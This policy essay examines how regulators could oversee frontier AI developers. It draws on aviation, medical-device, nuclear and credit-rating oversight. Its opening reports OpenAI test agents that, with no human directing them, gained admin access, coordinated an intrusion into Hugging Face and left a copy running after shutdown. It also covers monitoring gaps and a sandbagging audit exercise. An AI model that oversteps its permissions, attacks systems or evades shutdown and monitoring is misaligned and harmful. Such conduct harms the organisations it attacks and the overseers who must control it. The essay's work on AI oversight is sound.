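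- 5 July: another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator access to the package server. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.
- 10–13 July: about 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face.
- 19–20 July: after a further alert, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were involved.
- 23 July: OpenAI shut down the research models, though it found a last copy still running on 29 July.

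OpenAI calls the incident evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Nguyen and colleagues object that talk of "rogue" agents draws attention away from the managers who set the goals and the safeguards. Both can be accurate. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI chose the protections. OpenAI says it was not running its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this kind of test.

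The choice of tasks mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that got stuck on a task with no known solution rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far in saying there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. The agents exploited several previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI could hardly have predicted that exact route. The case against OpenAI is stronger on its response to the warnings, the first of which came more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it should have acted sooner on some early signals. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen an agent using one in May.

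A regulator could have found this weakness without predicting the attack, by asking which tests the monitors covered and running a drill to see who could stop a test. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Who can make OpenAI answer

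Hugging Face asked OpenAI to release the agents' full records to researchers and to provide computing power worth $100 million for cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Neither request was a lawsuit. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared. In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an outside assessor, published another with Redwood Research. Nguyen and colleagues note that METR's report did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards or investigation had been.

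State incident-reporting laws such as California's SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Even a compulsory report would have needed little more than a date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that officials often can't tell whether an incident meets the legal conditions for mandatory reporting until they have the information that a report should contain. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected or reveal a security failure, even if nobody was hurt.

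Criminal law is poorly suited to the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI system. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and that no human at OpenAI intended the hack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, sees a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether recklessly releasing a system that could do serious damage online should be an offence.

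Civil law offers more recourse. In September 2026 a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California, seeking a court order against further break-ins. The group claims that OpenAI staff caused the unauthorised access knowingly or through "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Lotz, a Californian law stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. OpenAI could still dispute other parts of the case, such as what its staff knew.

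California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, avoids the problem of intent by focusing on OpenAI's practices. The state's Attorney General argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, Boone reports. Those profits may be hard to calculate because OpenAI never sold the model mainly responsible for the attack.

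The complaint names two OpenAI organisations and up to 100 unidentified defendants, but no executive. Florida's lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT's users also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If California had a rule like the one for British bankers, its investigators would have known from the start which manager was responsible for restarting the tests on 7 July.

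The published accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says its monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and that the next day it connected this to Hugging Face and then notified that company. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Complete logs with reliable times could probably settle this, if the Attorney General can obtain them.

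*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. That is a poor excuse for ignoring warnings, but a reasonable complaint about using lawsuits to set safety rules, because a court order would bind only OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues list seven public bodies or groups of officials with inquiries into the incident, including the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate subcommittee, yet OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to restart the tests.

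## The developer's competence and safety culture

If OpenAI had needed permission to restart its tests in July 2026, the official in charge would have had to ask OpenAI's own staff what the agents had done and whether the repairs were good enough, because hardly anyone outside the company could have answered. The official would then have been judging the staff as much as the tests, especially whether they understood their system and would admit it if they didn't. Regulators of aircraft, medical software and nuclear plants have all tried to assess companies this way, with mixed results.

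### Why aviation regulators assess engineers

Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, argues that the FAA quietly assesses the people who build aircraft because it can't adequately assess the aircraft. His argument has four steps:

1. Technical rules don't apply themselves. Someone has to decide what a test should look like and whether the result is good enough.
2. Those decisions take hands-on knowledge, which engineers get from years of work on a particular system. FAA staff lack it, and a bigger budget would not give it to them.
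3. The FAA therefore deputises the manufacturer's own engineers, known as designees, to oversee tests and check compliance. They typically have 15 to 20 years' experience, and the manufacturer pays them.
4. The public has no reason to take a manufacturer's employees at their word. But FAA staff who work with these engineers can learn which of them are competent and honest, and can vouch for them.

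Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. He illustrates the first two steps with the bird-strike test for engines. The birds have to hit the engine at its most vulnerable point, so the engineers must agree where that is. It is usually the front edge of a fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird can move the greatest stress to the blade's root. The FAA specifies a speed of 200 knots. Critics objected that aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that a faster bird would make the test easier, because at 200 knots the blade cuts off a heavier slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this. An official who has never designed a fan blade can't easily settle the argument, and the bird's speed is only one setting in one of many tests.

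Delegation grew quickly as aircraft became more complex. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of designees under the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330%, while its certification staff grew by 31%. The ratio went from about 3 designees per FAA employee to 11, and in some specialised areas it passed 30. In 1993 Congress's auditors concluded that designees were doing 90 to 95% of the regulatory work.

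A shortage of money could also explain those numbers. But when the FAA reviewed its work on the Boeing 747-400 in 1989, it found that the branches for advanced computer systems had delegated an estimated 75 to 95% of test plans, while the branches for familiar matters such as aircraft structures had delegated the least. A lack of knowledge would explain that pattern better than a general lack of staff.

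Officials in other industries told interviewers they judge people too. One who worked for Britain's Ministry of Defence said one organisation could have some teams fit for safety-critical work and others "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". An oil industry regulator asked contractors not to replace key staff without consulting the regulator.

Designees answer to both the manufacturer and the FAA, whose interests may conflict. Several official reviews have dismissed this objection on the ground that a manufacturer wants safe aircraft as much as the FAA does. The DC-10 supports their argument, since a series of accidents ruined its reputation and sales, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete. Manufacturers may stake the whole company on a new model, which puts pressure on their engineers, and certification would be unnecessary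 if self-interest were enough.

Downer explains convincingly why the FAA depends on designees, but he offers much less evidence that the FAA judges them well. Airliners have a good safety record, but slow design change and long service histories could account for it. Engineers who respect one another can also share a blind spot. According to Downer, the FAA and the industry think of a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash, so they have paid less attention to smoke hoods and other equipment that would help people survive a crash.

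### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down.

The FAA had selected, trained and overseen the individual designees whom Downer describes, but this had changed by the time Boeing designed the 737 Max. From 2009, Boeing was authorised to choose and manage the engineers who acted for the FAA, so officials had less direct contact with them. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87% of the certification, including the plans that covered MCAS.

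The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, describes what failed to reach the FAA:

- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an older function, to avoid closer certification and more pilot training. A Boeing engineer who represented the FAA agreed.
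- In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.
- In 2016 another warning went unheeded. An engineer acting for the FAA asked colleagues at Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. The engineer did not pass these concerns to the FAA.

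Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure disputed this on at least one point. The committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says that an FAA requirement ruled out a design that depended on a single sensor. But the US Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

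Downer could cite the MAX as evidence for his account, since the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers and knew too little about the software to notice what was missing. But second-order regulation works only if engineers' doubts reach the regulator, and here they stayed inside the company. The FAA also did not always need hands-on knowledge to recognize a problem. Any official who was told that a pilot had taken ten seconds to respond could have seen that this was longer than the four seconds Boeing had assumed.

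The FAA was badly placed to assess another organization's safety culture because its own had problems. Its managers sometimes overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey from 2020, 49% of the aviation safety staff who responded thought that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report them.

### Reforms and reviews after the crashes

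In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf, and it can't delegate approval of a critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also penalises managers who interfere with those engineers' work.

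These rules directly address most of what went wrong, but they don't remove the company's influence over the evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee found that when the FAA retested the 737 MAX, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Boeing had earlier withheld a bad result on the same question. The inspector general's page still lists two of the 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule on certifying changes to existing models, under which Boeing presented the MAX as a version of a 1967 aircraft.

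The 2020 law also set up an expert panel to examine safety culture at companies that certify their own work. Its members held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. They reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture very differently, and that some staff doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

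Seven weeks earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Accident investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel, that nobody had put back the four bolts that secured it, and that the company had no record of the removal. The experts had begun their work before the accident. Their findings fit the accident well, but an inspector could not have known to look for missing bolts from a finding that managers and staff disagree about safety culture.

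### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

The FDA went further than the FAA and tried to make a company's quality part of the formal basis for approving its products. In 2017 it began a "precertification" pilot for medical software. A company that showed a "culture of quality and organizational excellence" would get a shorter review of each product, or perhaps none for low-risk ones, and would share data on how its products performed in use.

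The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) lists five principles a company had to meet: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. According to RAPS's *Apple, Verily and J&J Among 9 Selected*, 103 companies applied. The FDA chose Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because federal law requires an agency to get special approval before it asks ten or more people the same questions.

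In the appraisals described in the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a team that included experts in software, medicine, product review, compliance and business spent three or four days with each company. The FDA wanted the process to be collaborative, unlike an audit, and agreed with each company in advance which products and staff to examine. That probably encouraged honest companies to talk openly, but it would also have allowed a less honest one to present its best team.

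The FDA tested the idea in two ways. It first took applications it had already decided, replaced some of the software documents with a summary of a company appraisal, and gave them to reviewers. The reviewers generally said they could reach a decision. But the summary was a mock-up FDA staff had made from site visits and public comments. The test could show that reviewers would accept a good appraisal in place of documents, but not that appraisals could distinguish good companies from bad ones.

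Next, the FDA ran the shortened review alongside the normal one for new products, but only the normal review counted. In the presentation *U.S. FDA Update*, Shuren (2019) cautioned that the agency needed more appraisals before it could draw firm conclusions. The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reported that the amount of extra software information needed to match the normal review varied from case to case.

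The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, citing legal limits. It could use the new approach only for products going through De Novo, its route for novel devices, and few of the nine companies had such a product. Any special conditions it set for one of these products would also have applied to later, similar products from companies outside the pilot. It also could not require participants to provide more information than existing law did. Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, quotes the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson, who had warned the agency about these limits for years.

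Congress could remove that obstacle by passing a law. Silverman, who used to run the FDA's compliance work on devices, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves a second look and more support from Congress. But the pilot also ran into a measurement problem that legislation would not fix.

The appraisers started without fixed criteria, and the FDA later judged their results too unspecific to support decisions. The FDA collected more than 250 indicators that companies used, but these overlapped and had no standard definitions. Many would also be easy to distort once approval depended on them. For example, a company could reduce its number of complaints per unit sold by making it harder to complain. The FDA did find that records of how a process had performed over time were more informative than the written procedure.

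The FDA concluded that appraising a device's maker could not generally replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for moderate-risk devices. It also could not yet identify any low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. Lenz (2022), in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, suggests that the agency may have confirmed the need to review moderate-risk products even when their makers do well in an appraisal.

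A larger pilot with the same design would not have shown whether appraisals predict safety, because all nine companies had volunteered and the FDA had looked for good ones. To test this, the FDA would have had to appraise weak companies as well, withhold the results from the staff who reviewed the companies' products, and compare recalls some years later.

### How the nuclear industry assesses safety culture

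Nuclear regulators have thought about safety culture for longer than AI regulators have. The term, which became common after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when no one is checking. A 2011 policy statement from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists nine traits of a healthy safety culture, including a questioning attitude, leaders who show by their decisions that safety comes first, and an environment in which staff feel free to raise concerns.

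The NRC looks for these traits when its inspectors find a fault, rather than scoring plants on them. The inspectors consider whether something cultural contributed to the fault, such as a habit of working around a known defect. If the same cause keeps turning up, they ask the operator to deal with it. A plant whose performance gets bad enough may have to undergo an independent assessment, with surveys and interviews. This method ties a vague idea to specific events, but it means the NRC mostly studies a plant's culture after something has gone wrong.

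The industry also reviews itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends a week or two at each plant watching people work, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5. These reviewers have the hands-on knowledge that Downer thinks regulators lack. They also have a reason to be strict, since an accident at one plant would damage the whole industry and every operator would have to help pay for it. The industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, which may make plants more open with reviewers but also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the ratings predict safety.

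The best public evidence linking safety culture to safety performance comes from a survey that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) ran at 63 sites, nearly all the nuclear sites in the United States. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues analysed the answers of 2,876 workers in a 2014 paper in *Safety Science*. Sites with better scores tended to have better safety performance at the time, but the evidence that scores predicted later performance was weaker.

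A link between low safety ratings and accidents at a single point in time could run in either direction, because workers who have just been through an accident may rate their employer's safety lower. Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) pooled studies from many kinds of workplace and found that past injuries predicted low ratings better than low ratings predicted later injuries.

The rate of minor injuries can also be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. A company can be strict about handrails and hard hats while neglecting a pressure valve. Severe nuclear accidents are so rare that nobody can test statistically whether a safety culture score predicts them.

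### How Davis-Besse was missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through roughly six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water inside.

Davis-Besse had shown signs of corrosion for years. Rust and boric acid clogged filters in the building around the reactor so quickly that staff had to keep replacing them, and in 2000 someone photographed rust-coloured deposits running down from the reactor lid. In August 2001 the NRC asked operators of vulnerable plants to inspect their reactor lids for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency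 then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had made that decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, investigated in 2004 and found that NRC inspectors had known of some signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed them on. The NRC had also inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. INPO's reviewers had visited the plant while the hole was growing and also missed it.

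FirstEnergy's reputation therefore made the corrosion harder to find. A regulator that inspects a company less because it trusts the company gives up its best chance of learning that its trust was misplaced. FirstEnergy later concluded that its managers had put production first and done the minimum to satisfy the regulator. In 2006 it admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million.

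A bad culture is easy to see in hindsight, and many plants that never had a serious problem probably had some of the same habits. But the clogged filters were visible at the time, and an inspector would not have needed any view of the company's values to ask why staff were changing them so often.

### What an AI developer would find hard to stage

Much of what outsiders know about safety culture at AI developers comes from staff who leave. When Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Someone who has just lost an internal argument may exaggerate, but may also know more than any outsider. Silence from former staff is even harder to interpret. That same month, journalists revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI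 dropped those terms, but until then the lack of complaints was very poor evidence that former employees were satisfied.

A regulator can learn little from a safety policy, a training certificate or a senior manager with "safety" in their title, since a careless developer can have all of these. More useful evidence would be hard to fake or depend on people the company doesn't control.

A regulator could pick a few minor past alerts at random from the developer's records and find out who heard about each one and what they did. The first sighting of the agents' message board at OpenAI, the concerns at Boeing and the filters at Davis-Besse would all have been good places to start. A company would have to forge dated messages between many people to fake a convincing history for a randomly chosen alert.

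A regulator could also look for decisions that put safety ahead of commercial interests, such as postponing a release. Companies also postpone releases for commercial reasons and can later describe this as caution, so the regulator needs records of the reasons that date from before the decision. It is particularly informative to ask when someone last stopped a test because of what turned out to be a false alarm, and how that person's career has gone since. Staff are probably ignoring some real warnings if nobody has ever stopped work for a false alarm.

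Competence is easier to test than candour, because a developer that understands its models should be able to predict what they will do. Suppose a regulator asks a developer to predict 20 safety test results before a new model finishes training. For each, the developer gives a range that should contain the result nine times out of ten. If its ranges are that good and the results are independent, it has about an 87% chance of getting at least 17 right. If its ranges contain the result only six times out of ten, the chance is less than 2%. The regulator would have to limit how wide the ranges could be and have someone other than the developer run the tests. A developer that failed might still be honest and careful, but it should not get permission for anything that depends on its forecasts.

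Confidential interviews are the best way to find out what staff don't tell their managers, provided the regulator chooses whom to interview. If one employee in ten knows of a warning that managers suppressed, interviews with 20 randomly chosen employees have an 88% chance of including at least one who knows. If only one in 100 knows, the chance is 18%, so the regulator should also interview everyone in the teams that run dangerous tests, and people who have left the company. Interviewees must also be willing to speak. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report those risks to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Assessors who work inside a company for months may hear more than those who only visit.

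The number of incidents a developer reports is a poor measure of its candour, because a careful company notices more of them. A regulator can judge candour better by taking the incidents it learned of elsewhere and counting how many the company had already reported. An admission is the strongest evidence of candour when nobody else was likely to find out. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" risk is weaker evidence, because the incidents behind it were already known.

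No one yet knows how well any of these signs predicts accidents. The nuclear industry had 63 sites to compare and still got an uncertain answer, and there are far fewer frontier developers. A regulator should therefore use these signs mainly to decide where to look more closely. If a developer loses track of warnings or can't predict its own test results, the regulator has good reason to inspect it more often and demand wider safety margins. Good results should not lead to fewer inspections, since that is how the NRC missed the hole at Davis-Besse. They could reasonably lead to a faster decision, so that honest companies gain something from opening their records.

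Any such judgement also goes out of date when people leave. An aircraft manufacturer's designees often stay for decades, but an AI developer can lose most of a safety team in a few months. A regulator that grants permission partly because of who runs the monitoring could require the company to consult it before replacing those people, as the oil industry's regulator did.

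## The assessor's access, independence and expertise

An official who can't judge a developer directly may accept a certificate from an outside assessor. The certificate is informative only if the assessor would have caught a problem. For example, imagine that 20% of submitted systems are unsafe and the assessor passes all the safe ones. If it catches 90% of the unsafe systems, about 2% of certified systems are unsafe, but if it catches only 10%, about 18% are. The certificates could look identical in both cases, so the official has to know how good the assessor is.

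Letting developers choose their assessor increases the risk that an unsafe system will be certified. If three assessors each miss 10% of unsafe systems, independently of one another, a developer that can try all three has a 27% chance of getting an unsafe system certified.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In the years before 2008, they gave their highest grade, triple-A, to thousands of securities backed by American home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

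The bank that created a security chose the agencies and paid them, so an agency stricter than its rivals could lose the business. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the agencies also wrongly assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide. The effect of who pays is easier to see in the 1970s. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that in the years between, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same corporate bonds. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

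The agencies also relied on the banks' data about the loans and did not have to check whether borrowers earned what their applications said. A 2006 law let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervise the agencies but barred it from regulating their methods.

The agencies also had little to fear from investors' lawsuits, because they could argue that ratings were opinions, which American law protects as free speech. In 2010 Congress removed a special exemption from liability for ratings quoted in a prospectus. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Some new securities could not legally be sold without a quoted rating, so the SEC stopped enforcing that requirement within days. An AI regulator could face the same problem if it made assessors liable for every harm that a certified model caused, because good assessors might refuse the work. They would more readily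 accept liability for careless assessment, up to a stated limit.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to reduce the conflict of interest. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group from a sample of 473 plants. The regulator assigned each auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the change in payment alone, but a regulator could copy all of them.

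### The PIP breast implants

In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had PIP implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system for years as a notified body, the kind of assessor that the EU's AI Act also uses.

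TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. It announced every visit in advance and never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder told police that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. Comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold would have exposed the fraud, whatever the staff had hidden in the factory.

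EU law already allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits, but the court held that they had no general duty to do so, or to examine records or products, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. Manufacturers chose and paid their notified bodies, so a body that made surprise visits when its competitors didn't would have been less attractive to them. This is a good reason to require inspections rather than just allow them. The EU now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples as part of it.

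An FDA inspector went to PIP's factory in 2000 and found at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. This shows that someone with no commercial tie to PIP could find serious faults there while TÜV Rheinland continued to certify the company. It doesn't prove that the FDA would have caught the silicone fraud, because the inspector was looking at a different product, saline implants.

PIP went bankrupt, which left the assessor as one of the few parties able to compensate the women. The Court of Justice left liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim in 2017, while an appeal court in Paris held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021, 11 years after the discovery. When liability takes this long to establish and depends on the country, it gives an assessor only a weak reason to check more carefully.

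### Levels of access

An AI developer could do what PIP did by giving the assessor one model and its customers another. Whether the assessor would notice depends on its access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, listed in the first four rows below. More recent proposals include interviews with staff.

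| Access | What the assessor can do | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Send the model questions and tasks | The model has a certain ability; its error rate on a stated test is within a limit |
| Some internals ("grey-box") | Also see, for example, how probable the model considered other answers | The same claims, with a better view of near misses |
| All internals ("white-box") | Examine, retrain and alter the model | The model lacks an ability even after retraining; with much less confidence, it has no hidden objective |
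| Documents, code and data ("outside-the-box") | Compare the company's statements with its records | The company ran the tests it reported; training did not reward a certain behaviour |
| Staff | Ask how people made decisions and what went wrong | The company follows its procedures; it takes warnings seriously |

White-box access helps an assessor test claims that a model lacks some property, partly because it makes an unsuccessful search more informative. An assessor who sees only outputs has to guess which prompts might defeat a model's safeguards, but one who can see the internals can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer. If an assessor with that access still can't break the safeguards, that is better evidence of their strength than a failed attempt using outputs alone.

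A developer does not have to give assessors a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that assessors could run their analyses through a special interface or on the developer's premises, which reduces the risk of theft.

An assessor could have access to all of a model's internals and still know nothing about the company, so the kinds of access can't be ranked from least to most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. An assessor could have learned about the gap in OpenAI's monitoring from a document or a conversation, but not from the model.

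### Assurance levels

A certificate should therefore say how much its issuer saw. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

| Level | Typical length | Typical access | Deception by the company | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Unlikely to detect it | Possible now |
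| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals; logs, safety cases and past incidents; interviews in several departments | Unlikely to detect it | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internals; authority to examine any concern | Aims to detect it | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and management | Aims to rule out any that matters | Not yet feasible |

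Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Both levels are feasible today and can catch honest mistakes, but they offer the least protection against fraudulent companies like PIP, the kind a regulator should worry about most. AAL-2 does include a useful check for swapped products, in which auditors build a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with the model customers use. A government can also offset some of this weakness with legal powers that private auditors lack, such as prosecuting managers who lie to it.

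The levels are also meant to prevent what the paper calls "abstraction errors", in which an audit examines one part of a company correctly but leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, auditors might find that a developer's public chatbot is well controlled but never learn that an experimental model has wider permissions inside the company. Or they might test a chatbot properly a week before the developer connects it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Any permit based on the audit should presumably lapse at the same time.

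The paper has dozens of contributors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Several work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce (a nonprofit research lab), which are among the organisations most likely to be hired if auditing expands. That is a reason to scrutinise the paper's recommendation for more auditing, though people who do this work are also best placed to say what an audit can't detect.

### Who knows enough to assess a frontier developer

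Wide access helps little if the assessor can't interpret what they see. The auditors in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise misjudged most of the models even though they could examine the internals. After Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

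Most people with the skills an assessor needs are people developers want to hire. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated, and found that the analysts tended to inflate those companies' ratings shortly before they moved. Companies can also do harm by hiring from the regulator. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG recruited staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American auditors, and obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG then improved the files for those audits, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty.

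Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. The drawback is that someone who left a developer last month understands its systems better than someone who left two years ago. Because the field is so small, a regulator might reasonably let recent employees advise on an assessment of their old company but not sign it.

Auditors also need oversight. The paper recommends a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body could start with the method from Gujarat and have a second team repeat a random selection of each auditor's tests. For claims that a problem is absent, a repeated test may fail in the same way as the original, so the body could count how many planted problems each auditor finds.

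### Executive Order 14409 and the FINRA proposal

The United States has no such body, and its federal government has no general power to license AI models. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary procedure for testing them. It requires several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

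The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. If the tests showed that a model was extremely dangerous, officials could warn the developer and ask for a delay, but they would need some other law to prevent the release. The tests also leave out most of what the public might want a government to check, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons or pursues hidden objectives. Thirty days is about as long as the shorter audits at AAL-1.

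Critics object that one agency both sets the standard and applies it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Regulators commonly do both jobs. The FAA, for example, writes rules for aircraft and certifies them. But the FAA publishes its rules, so manufacturers and the public can argue about whether it has applied them correctly, while nobody outside government can do that with a classified test.

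Secrecy has an advantage, because a developer can't train a model to pass a test using questions the developer has never seen. A better answer to the critics might be to keep the questions secret but publish the threshold in general terms, and to have a second agency without the NSA's other interests review a sample of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a means of attack. The NSA breaks into foreign computers, so it has reasons both to want and to fear a model that is good at hacking.

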